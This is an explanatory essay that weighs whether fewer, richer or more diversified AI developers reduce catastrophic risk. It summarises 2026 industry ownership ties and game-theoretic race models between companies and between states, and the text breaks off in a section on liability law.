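# Whether concentrated market and political power can reduce catastrophic risk from AI

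## What concentrated power means and who holds it in AI

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They and their investors also control much of the computing power, money and political access that the work depends on. Researchers disagree about whether this concentration makes a catastrophe more or less likely, for example whether the world would be safer with one or two rich AI developers than with ten struggling ones.

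Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger. It includes existential risk, the chance of harm that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control of a system; and systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Most risk management was still voluntary as of February 2026, so it depends a good deal on what each company wants to do about safety and can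 afford to do.

The question about rich and struggling developers changes both the number of companies and how much money each one has. These can vary separately, since ten developers could all be rich, or two could both be a few months from bankruptcy. Neither measures how much influence the companies have with governments.

### Market power, diversification and political influence

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices, pace or terms without losing its business to rivals. A developer with a lot of market power could hold back a finished model for three more months of testing without losing its customers. Supporters of concentration expect market power to lower catastrophic risk by letting developers make such delays with little loss of business. They contrast this with a race, meaning competition in which the reward for arriving first leads developers to spend less time or effort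 on safety than they otherwise would.

Diversification means holding several lines of business, so that some can make up for a loss in another. On this account, it should lower risk because a company with valuable businesses outside AI can survive without the next model and has more to lose if that model does great damage.

Political influence is a firm's ability to affect laws, regulators and public debate through lobbying, spending, expertise or access. The hope is that a developer that wants safety rules and has enough influence can persuade legislators to impose them on its competitors as well as itself.

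People often confuse market power, conglomerate size and political influence because the largest technology companies have all three, but an organization can have one without the others. A start-up whose model nobody can match has market power for as long as its lead lasts, but only one line of business. A conglomerate can earn billions from advertising while its AI models trail competitors' and would lose customers over a small price rise. A laboratory with few customers and little money may still have scientists whose advice ministers seek. Evidence about one kind of power therefore does not carry over to another. For example, evidence that monopolists delay risky products would not show whether conglomerates do.

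### Why a catastrophe is not an ordinary loss

Much of the disagreement is about externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. Suppose a dye works saves $10,000 a year by leaving the filter out of its drain, and this kills $50,000 of stock at a fish farm downstream. The dye works gains, even though the two businesses together are $40,000 worse off. If the owner of the dye works bought the fish farm, they would install the filter, because the $50,000 loss would now be theirs too. Economists call this internalizing the cost.

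Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, apply the idea to AI. Foundation models are large models, like those behind ChatGPT, that users can adapt to many tasks. Vipra and Korinek write that concentration may let producers better internalize the risks of accidents and malicious use, since competitive pressure might push them to release products sooner and invest less in safety research. But they also write that when an economy relies on one or a few models, the weaknesses of those models affect all of it, and that concentration may increase regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's.

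The fish farm is an easy case because one buyer can own everything the pollution affects, whereas no company owns everything an AI catastrophe would affect. In an invented example, releasing a model early earns its developer an extra $2 billion but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than a year of world output. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion, five times the gain. But a developer worth $1.5 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $150 million, and it expects to profit from the release. Liability law can make the company pay for some of the harm, but only up to what the company is worth.

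When an ordinary product fails, the loss falls largely on shareholders who chose to bear it, competitors fill the gap, and somebody learns from the mistake. Insurers can cover such failures because only a few of their customers suffer one in any given year. A catastrophe that hits everyone harms the insurer, the competitors and the company's other divisions at the same time, and most of its victims never bought a share. An existential catastrophe also leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.

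### The industry in late 2026

Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to keep producing the most advanced AI models. Training such a model is very expensive and running it is cheap, so the average cost of serving a customer falls as sales grow. Early entrants also have an advantage, and talent, data and computing power are scarce. Vipra and Korinek thought these conditions pushed the market toward natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less advanced models. They advised that antitrust authorities, which enforce the law against monopolization and agreements between competitors that restrain trade, keep the market open to challengers, and that other regulators hold the leading producers to safety and quality standards, much as they do with utilities.

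Monopoly has not arrived. At the start of December 2026 the American side of the industry has several large developers, and they fall into two groups. (Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba stand outside the American companies' web of shareholdings.)

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all have major businesses outside AI. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion on revenue of $90.0 billion for the three months to June 30, 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June stock market listing at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Companies like these can pay for AI out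 of other income. They also have more to lose from an AI failure. Microsoft's annual report lists "responsible AI failures", along with data breaches, among the events that could damage its brands.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on AI for their income, and neither is struggling. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure of a year earlier. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, closed on November 20 with gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies raised another $26.0 billion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still private but reportedly raised $11 billion in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is in the same range as Anthropic's (Deutscher, 2026).

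The two groups differ in how they would fare in a bad year. In October, OpenAI lowered its fundraising target by $10 billion after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. Anthropic looks sturdier, with $131 billion on hand before its IPO and positive cash flow in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing. But he also finds that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand for AI stalled, Anthropic's revenue could not cover those contracts, whereas Microsoft would have a disappointing division.

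The groups are less distinct than their labels suggest, because the diversified companies now earn substantial revenue from the others. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI alone brought the company $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of its revenue. That is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

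### Who owns whom

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as the only large technology company invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Salesforce and Zoom as those invested in Anthropic. The ties have since multiplied. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. All three had paid in full by October, when the round stood at about $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Microsoft and Nvidia had also committed money to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Both invested more in the private sale that accompanied the IPO.

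The best ownership figures for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives percentages for OpenAI's two largest shareholders that match the company's October 2025 restructuring, though later share sales have probably diluted those stakes a little.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Source |
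|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $50 billion, about 6% at the price of the 2026 round | Lichtenberg; OpenAI |
| Google | 13.4% | none reported | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025, more at the IPO | about 27% | Fortune; Pritchard |
| Nvidia | $10 billion committed in 2025, more at the IPO | $30 billion, about 3.5% at the price of the 2026 round | Fortune; OpenAI |
| SoftBank | none reported | about 13% | 凤凰网 |
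| OpenAI Foundation | none reported | 26% | Pritchard |

Amazon's share of Anthropic would rise to 23.6% if it converted all the notes it holds, Lichtenberg reports, but the terms include a cap that Amazon has so far chosen not to waive. Google's contract limits its stake to 15%.

A large stake in an AI company does not necessarily bring control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders hold, through a company they organized, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial interest, elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, although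 Microsoft's stake is about as large as the foundation's. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) suspects that the big companies avoid controlling stakes only because such stakes would draw scrutiny. He regards the investments as hedges in case their own AI work falls short.

Any influence the investors have over Anthropic comes more from contracts than from votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also rents chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, according to a funding announcement published in May by GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which keeps a fee. In its filing, Anthropic told investors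 that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the deals create deep conflicts of interest.

All this makes it hard to say how many independent developers there are. When a business switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses a customer. But Google owns 13.4% of any profit Anthropic makes on the sale, may well rent out the chips that run the model, and collects a fee if the business buys through Google's cloud. Google still has reason to want the customer back, but less than a company with no stake would.

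### Four views

People take roughly four views of such an industry. Some want fewer frontier developers because they think a smaller field would race less. Others care less about the number of developers than about what each stands to lose, and would rather see frontier AI inside large, diversified firms than in companies that depend on it. A third group values powerful developers to the extent that they help secure a political limit on the pace of development that binds every developer. A fourth group opposes the other three because it regards concentration as itself a danger, and it wants to keep any company from becoming too powerful for governments and the public to check.

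## The case that fewer developers would race less

A developer that delays a finished model for more testing may lose its market if a competitor is close behind. A developer is more likely to have a close competitor if it has nine competitors than if it has one, and all ten face the same choice. People who want fewer frontier developers think companies cut safety work short more because of this pressure than because of carelessness, and they expect mergers to reduce the pressure.

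They also argue that a catastrophe would ruin every developer, no matter which one caused it. One of ten equal developers would therefore bear only a tenth of the industry's loss from a risk it took, while a sole developer would bear all of it.

Several researchers have modeled these two points mathematically. Their models show what must be true for a smaller field of developers to be safer, though they can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

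### A race with shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the version of the argument that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

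A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful competitor gets between 0 and 1, depending on a parameter called enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when it has more competitors. The expected harm from a team's shortcut therefore shrinks as the field grows, while the benefit stays the same. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the probability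 of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The risk of disaster is higher when teams know more about their competitors. If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to drop enough precautions that the runner-up gives up trying to undercut it. The smaller its lead, the more precautions it has to drop, and adding teams shrinks the average gap between the top two. For the same enmity and maximum capability, the probability of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

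This is a reason to encourage teams to merge, but in the same model merging can raise the risk when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, so that skill matters much more than shortcuts, the formula gives a disaster probability of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. With a maximum capability of 1, so that shortcuts decide the race, the probability is 56% for two teams and 72% for five.

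Later work has also qualified the finding about information. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a 2022 working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that publicly revealing capabilities usually lowers risk. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

The result also depends on enmity, or how much each team minds losing. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the model multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so four teams are exactly as safe as two teams with twice the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims as well as merging teams.

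### Speed, safety and money

That model leaves out money, which is central to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this paper, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of arriving first, while spending on safety slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe.

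When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its portion into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and the AGI that eventually arrives is more likely to cause doom.

Once the number of firms grows past a critical size, firms race even though the expected value of getting AGI is negative. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth −100 to every firm, and any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom. Building AGI then has an expected value of −20, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a competitor is going to build it anyway, staying out has an expected value of −60, so the firm races. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so they may as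 well try to win. According to the article, this is one reason why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

More resources per firm bring AGI sooner on either side of the critical size. Below it, they also make AGI safer when it comes, because firms can fund safety as well as speed, but above it they make doom more likely. A plausible reason is that firms in a crowded race are mainly trying to stop someone else from getting there first, and spending on safety doesn't help with that.

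Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imply that two rich developers would be safer than ten struggling ones, both because they are fewer and because they are richer, if two is below the critical size and ten is above it. In that case, giving the ten more money would make things worse, so money alone doesn't make developers safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But the critical size is hard to determine because it depends on how valuable AGI would be and how much safety a dollar buys, and nobody has measured either.

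### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research into stronger AI models. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Devoting a larger share to research into stronger models ends the period sooner.

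Danger is modeled as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11% that a catastrophe happens in that year. Developers share the hazard because a loss of control at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain.

Delay reduces the hazard because it gives safety research time to work. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But each extra month also prolongs exposure to the dangerous models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard per month of delay the value of a month. It is 0.083 when developers put half their computing power into research, and it falls as development slows.

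But developers also compete for a commercial prize, Π. Every developer that survives the takeoff period has a business worth B, and one of them also wins Π. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch later. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a competitor by 2.5.

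It helps to work through the choice for one of three level developers when the prize is worth 3B:

1. Each developer has a one in three chance of the prize, so its expected stake is B plus a third of 3B, or 2B.
2. Arriving a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3B that is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of its stake.
3. Getting the stake a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, the monthly discount rate r. The total gain from a month's haste is 2.75%.
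4. The developer's own haste adds only a third of the hazard that haste by all three would add, so it counts only a third of the value of a month.
5. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

That last figure is the racing hurdle, the cut in catastrophe hazard that a developer requires before it will delay another month. For N developers the hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where π = Π/(Π+NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry. The discount rate r is multiplied by N because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard. The second term is the reward for taking the prize from N−1 competitors.

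A common rule that limits every developer's pace equally changes both parts. Somebody wins the prize whatever the pace, so moving faster no longer helps a developer win it, and whoever sets the rule weighs the whole hazard. The hurdle drops to r, or 0.25% a month. A sole developer is in the same position because it has no rivals to beat or share the hazard with, so the first row of the table uses Gan's figures for a common rule.

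| Developers | Nr (% a month) | Contest part (% a month) | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or a common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

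Adding a fifth developer raises the hurdle again, but the probability stays at 81% because research already uses all the computing power not used for safety.

These probabilities are scenario values, not estimates of the danger from AI. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, as in that example. The three-developer row is therefore an input, and the model calculates how much the risk changes with the number of developers.

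The table provides considerable support for the case for fewer developers, but most of the fall in risk comes from going from two developers to one, while merging four into three barely reduces it.

The table also depends heavily on κ, which measures how much a head start counts and which nobody has observed. The number of competitors matters mostly because beating them helps a developer win the prize. If a head start counted half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49%, lower than the table's 53% for two. If arriving early made no difference to who won the prize, the chance with three developers would be 12%.

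### Where the result weakens

In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so each developer's share shrinks as others join. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of competition, but it is an odd description of laboratories, since a second laboratory with its own models is a second place where something can go wrong.

Gan therefore also calculates a version where each developer brings a fixed amount of hazard, so adding a competitor no longer dilutes a developer's responsibility for its own risks. With the same values as before, the formula gives hurdles of 0.75% a month for one developer, 7.5% for two, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Going from five developers to three would therefore make the remaining three slightly more impatient. Total risk still rises with the number of developers across the range Gan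 calculates, from one to five, but now partly because there are more sources of danger.

The effect is also smaller if AI is less dangerous than the example assumes. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the original case. The hurdle for three racing developers falls from 33 times that of a common rule to about 7 times. Below roughly 12%, no value of κ makes three developers choose the assumed pace, because the hazard is too small to hold them back even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10%, but they did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than AI development in general. They therefore don't show that the real risk at full speed is below 12%. If those estimates are nevertheless about right, a merger would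 reduce risk by less than the table shows.

In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so removing a developer also removes its chips. This is more like closing a laboratory than merging two, because a merged company would keep both sets of chips and could move faster with them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources constant when they change the number of firms, which is closer to a merger, and still find that fewer firms are safer. However, their result gives only the direction of the effect, so it doesn't show that the specific numbers in the table would hold for a merger.

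Finally, the developers in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it for the whole period, while real companies can speed up or pause as events unfold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two equally advanced firms pause together as long as AI has not advanced too far ahead of safety.

### Slowing the race without a merger

If the race causes most of the harm, ending it should prevent most of that, and a merger is only one way to end it. Gan considers another, in which every developer immediately publishes its findings about AI capabilities. A developer's extra research then advances its competitors as much as itself, so it cannot gain a lead. That research also adds to a hazard that everyone faces on the same path, so the developer weighs that whole hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner. The hurdle falls to 0.25% a month,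 the same as under a common rule, without reducing the number of companies.

Openness helps in Gan's model because competitors receive a rival's discoveries and so have already caught up. It does harm in *Racing to the Precipice* because competitors learn how far ahead a rival is but still have to catch up.

No company comes close to the ideal of publishing all its research immediately. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that part. Foreign competitors can also read what is published. The model counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so it leaves out what criminals or terrorists might do with the published work. The result is more useful as evidence about what drives the race than as a recommendation to publish everything.

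Shareholdings in rivals, such as Google's in Anthropic, may also weaken the incentive to race. Gan finds that halving the prize's share of what is at stake, from 50% to 25%, lowers the risk with three developers from 75% to 49% if κ stays the same. Google's 13.4% stake would have a much smaller effect, and it weakens only Google's incentive.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that even adding a developer can make the race safer in some circumstances, if the entrant is public and cautious. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful too. The same reasoning applies to a private company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly, because its competitors feel less pressure and slow down. However, Gan finds that a lone developer can achieve far less this way than a common rule would.

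### Helping one developer pull ahead

Concentration tends to increase because one company gets more money or chips than the others and pulls ahead, and rarely because three equal companies become two. A supporter of concentration might welcome that lead, especially if the company is cautious.

Jensen and colleagues tested the idea with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer performs relative to the others, the more likely it is to win. A disaster harms every developer, including those that lost. A government or chip supplier can offer one developer cheaper computing power.

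A large enough discount on computing power for one developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low. If that developer can buy computing power for almost nothing, its competitors become practically unable to compete, and it can spend its cheap resources on safety. This is perhaps the purest case for concentration in the literature, but it assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued better performance for its own sake would have less reason to turn to safety after beating its competitors.

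When better performance makes safety substantially harder to achieve, a modest discount for one of two equal developers lowers overall safety, though a larger one raises it. Subsidizing the more cautious developer doesn't reliably help either. In the main version of the model, the cautious developer is the one that believes safety is more expensive to achieve. If its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidizing the cautious developer is the better choice, at least when only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But if the cautious developer is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

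Subsidizing the more cautious developer may not reduce the overall risk, because its competitor cuts corners to keep up and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety. In some cases, it is better to subsidize the less cautious developer. That developer is more sensitive to competitive pressure, so an advantage reduces its corner-cutting more, while the cautious developer will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

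Some experimental evidence supports this picture of the developer left behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster but built up a risk to the person choosing it. Participants became more willing to take it when they fell behind. Every race had two participants, so the experiment tested the effect of a gap between competitors but not the effect of their number.

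Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, mostly with two developers, and did not prove them in general. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to reach a safe monopoly gradually, because the transition may include a stage in which one developer is ahead, another is desperate, and both are more dangerous than when they were even.

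This is consistent with the finding that a cautious public project calms its competitors. They have less to fear from a project that has committed itself to going slowly, whereas a subsidized company is still trying to win and puts some of its extra computing power into performance.

### A monopolist counts only its own losses

If developers merged until only one remained, its hurdle would be 0.25% a month. That is much lower than the hurdle for racing developers, but it is still chosen to maximize profit. Gan's common rule likewise maximizes the developers' joint profit. The profit calculation includes the loss of what the companies own in a catastrophe, but not the losses to everyone else.

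A monopolist, like the $1.5 trillion developer in the earlier example, would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. If everyone else would lose nine times as much as the company, then, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, someone who counted all the losses would accept a month of delay for as little as a 0.025% cut in hazard, a tenth of what the monopolist would require. The multiple would be far higher than nine if the catastrophe killed everyone.

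Gan also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which may be a great deal if AI is going to cure diseases. This loss is a reason to move faster, and if the risk is small, a monopolist could even move too slowly. But if the risk is anywhere near as large as in Gan's main scenario, the benefits of haste seem unlikely to outweigh the losses that the company ignores, so even a monopolist would move faster than society should want.

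A real monopolist might also reduce risk much less than the one in the table. To get the risk down to 6%, it would have to limit research to 0.06% of its computing power and spend nearly six years on a period it could finish in 18 months. Gan's model doesn't include sales of improved products along the way, so the company has no incentive to move sooner. If a common rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, close to the 53% for two developers that race. The low risk in the top row comes from years of waiting, which a lack of competitors makes feasible but does not require.

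### Races between states

All the mergers discussed so far could take place within one country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race between the United States and China could still erode safety. The race would leave less time for AI safety research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a greater than 10% chance of losing control of AI.

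*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an AI race as a game between two states that must decide when to deploy AGI. Waiting allows more safety research, but whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize. If the AGI turns out to be unsafe, both states are ruined.

In a hypothetical case, deployment costs $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each state $100 trillion. Each state's expected loss from ruin is then $20 trillion if either state deploys. A state that deploys also spends $1 trillion and gets an 80% chance of the prize. A state that holds back while the other deploys also has the $20 trillion expected loss, but gets nothing. Because that loss is the same either way, it doesn't affect the choice, and deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than $1.25 trillion.

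Yet a state with no rival would not deploy until the prize was worth $26.25 trillion, enough to cover the risk. Rival states would each deploy at a loss if the prize was worth between $1.25 trillion and $26.25 trillion, a range Tan calls the suicide region. Even if ruin cost $1,000 trillion, the race would still start at $1.25 trillion, while the threshold for a state with no rival would rise to $251.25 trillion. A state with no rival would still deploy too early for the world as a whole, because it ignores the other state's losses. In the original example, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize was worth $51.25 trillion.

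Merging American companies does nothing about this, since the game has two players both before and after the merger. Gan's formula leads to a similar conclusion if one stretches it to cover foreign competitors. With one American developer and one Chinese developer, the hurdle is 5.0% a month (the two-developer row of the table), 20 times that of a true monopolist. On those numbers, domestic mergers could lower the probability to 53% at best. Lowering it to 6% would require an American-Chinese merger or agreement.

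Tan's result does depend on the strong assumption that a state cannot reduce the danger by holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if a misaligned AI can cause doom even when its builder has lost the race. A second project then adds risk that dropping it would remove, and sometimes the only stable outcome is for both sides to pause. Tan also acknowledges a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way. Whether the United States and China are already in such a race is a political question that neither model resolves.

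Developers race harder when they believe they are more careful than their rivals. In the example above, suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then appears to reduce its expected losses from ruin by $10 trillion, ten times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even an AGI with no economic value. If both states think this way, both hurry. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each justified moving quickly by the belief that their own company would handle the technology more safely than others. A merger would leave fewer companies to reason this way about each other, but the merged company could still apply the same reasoning to China.

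Concentration could make a race between states safer if it gave one state a long lead that it could verify. Tan describes a period when reliable monitoring shows the leader that its rival cannot deploy for a long time, so the leader can act like a monopolist and prioritize safety. Merging a country's developers into a national champion with all their chips and researchers might lengthen this period. But monitoring also shows the rival how close the leader is to finishing, and Tan expects a state that sees it is about to lose to deploy whatever it has, safe or not. The alternative to merging, open publication, would give away the lead entirely.

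## The case that a large, diversified company has more to lose

Mergers between AI developers leave fewer, larger companies, and some supporters of concentration care mainly about the size. They have four reasons for preferring companies like Google and Microsoft to companies that sell only AI.

A company with other income can afford to hold a model back. A company with large assets can pay for harm that would bankrupt a smaller one, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it more. An AI disaster would also drive customers away from a diversified company's other products. And many of its shareholders own shares in nearly every listed company, so they would bear losses from a disaster that the company itself would not.

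These reasons are strongest for an accident that costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and weakest for one that kills everyone.

### Income from elsewhere

A start-up that lives on investors' money has to show results before the money runs out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric to examine how this pressure affects safety. In the model, a company can fail by earning too little or by causing an accident it cannot pay for. Owners want to avoid both because they would lose their future profits as well as their current assets. They may spend even more on safety than society would want if an accident is the more likely cause of failure. But if poor earnings are the more likely cause, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and owners spend even less on it than their limited assets alone would lead them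 to.

Trout thinks poor earnings are the main threat to AI start-ups. A start-up that stops growing may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder, so a rare catastrophe seems remote by comparison. Studies of airlines and other businesses under financial strain support this view.

This is a reason to prefer developers whose survival doesn't depend on a single product. But the argument is about financial distress, which a specialist with plenty of cash doesn't face. When Trout wrote about Anthropic, it was worth around $60 billion and losing money. Anthropic is now in much better shape, so the argument fits smaller developers better, though it would fit Anthropic and OpenAI again in a slump.

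A company that can afford to wait may not want to. It can spend the same money on more chips and develop AI faster, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources make a race with many competitors more dangerous.

### What spreading risk can do

Investors have a standard formula for the effect of diversification. Suppose a company has n lines of business of equal size. The yearly return on each has a variance of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the company's overall return is then

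σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

The 1/n term comes from luck specific to each line of business. It shrinks as the company adds lines, because good luck in one offsets bad luck in another. The term with ρ comes from luck that the lines share, so adding lines doesn't remove it.

If a company has ten lines of business, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 30%, the company's standard deviation is 9.5% when the lines are uncorrelated. It rises to 18% at a correlation of 0.3 and 30% at a correlation of 1, the same as for a company with one line.

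In an ordinary year, some of a large technology company's businesses are largely independent of each other, while others rise and fall together. Microsoft's software sales don't depend much on Xbox, for example, but a slump in AI would hurt both its cloud business and its stake in OpenAI.

In a global catastrophe, losses across a company's lines of business are perfectly correlated. If an engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid shut down much of the economy, having ten lines of business would protect the company no better than having one.

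The formula also describes only the company's returns. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 whether its developer has one line of business or ten. Diversification helps the company survive the accident, but it can make the public safer only by changing what the company decides to do.

Diversification could make managers more patient with AI, or it could lead them to take bolder bets in every division, including AI. A company that can tolerate a standard deviation of 30% overall could let each of ten unrelated lines of business run at 95%, so the arithmetic gives no reason to expect patience.

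### What a court can collect

Liability law is supposed to make companies take into account the harm they do to others. It works poorly when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for the harm it causes, because liability beyond the company's assets doesn't deter it.

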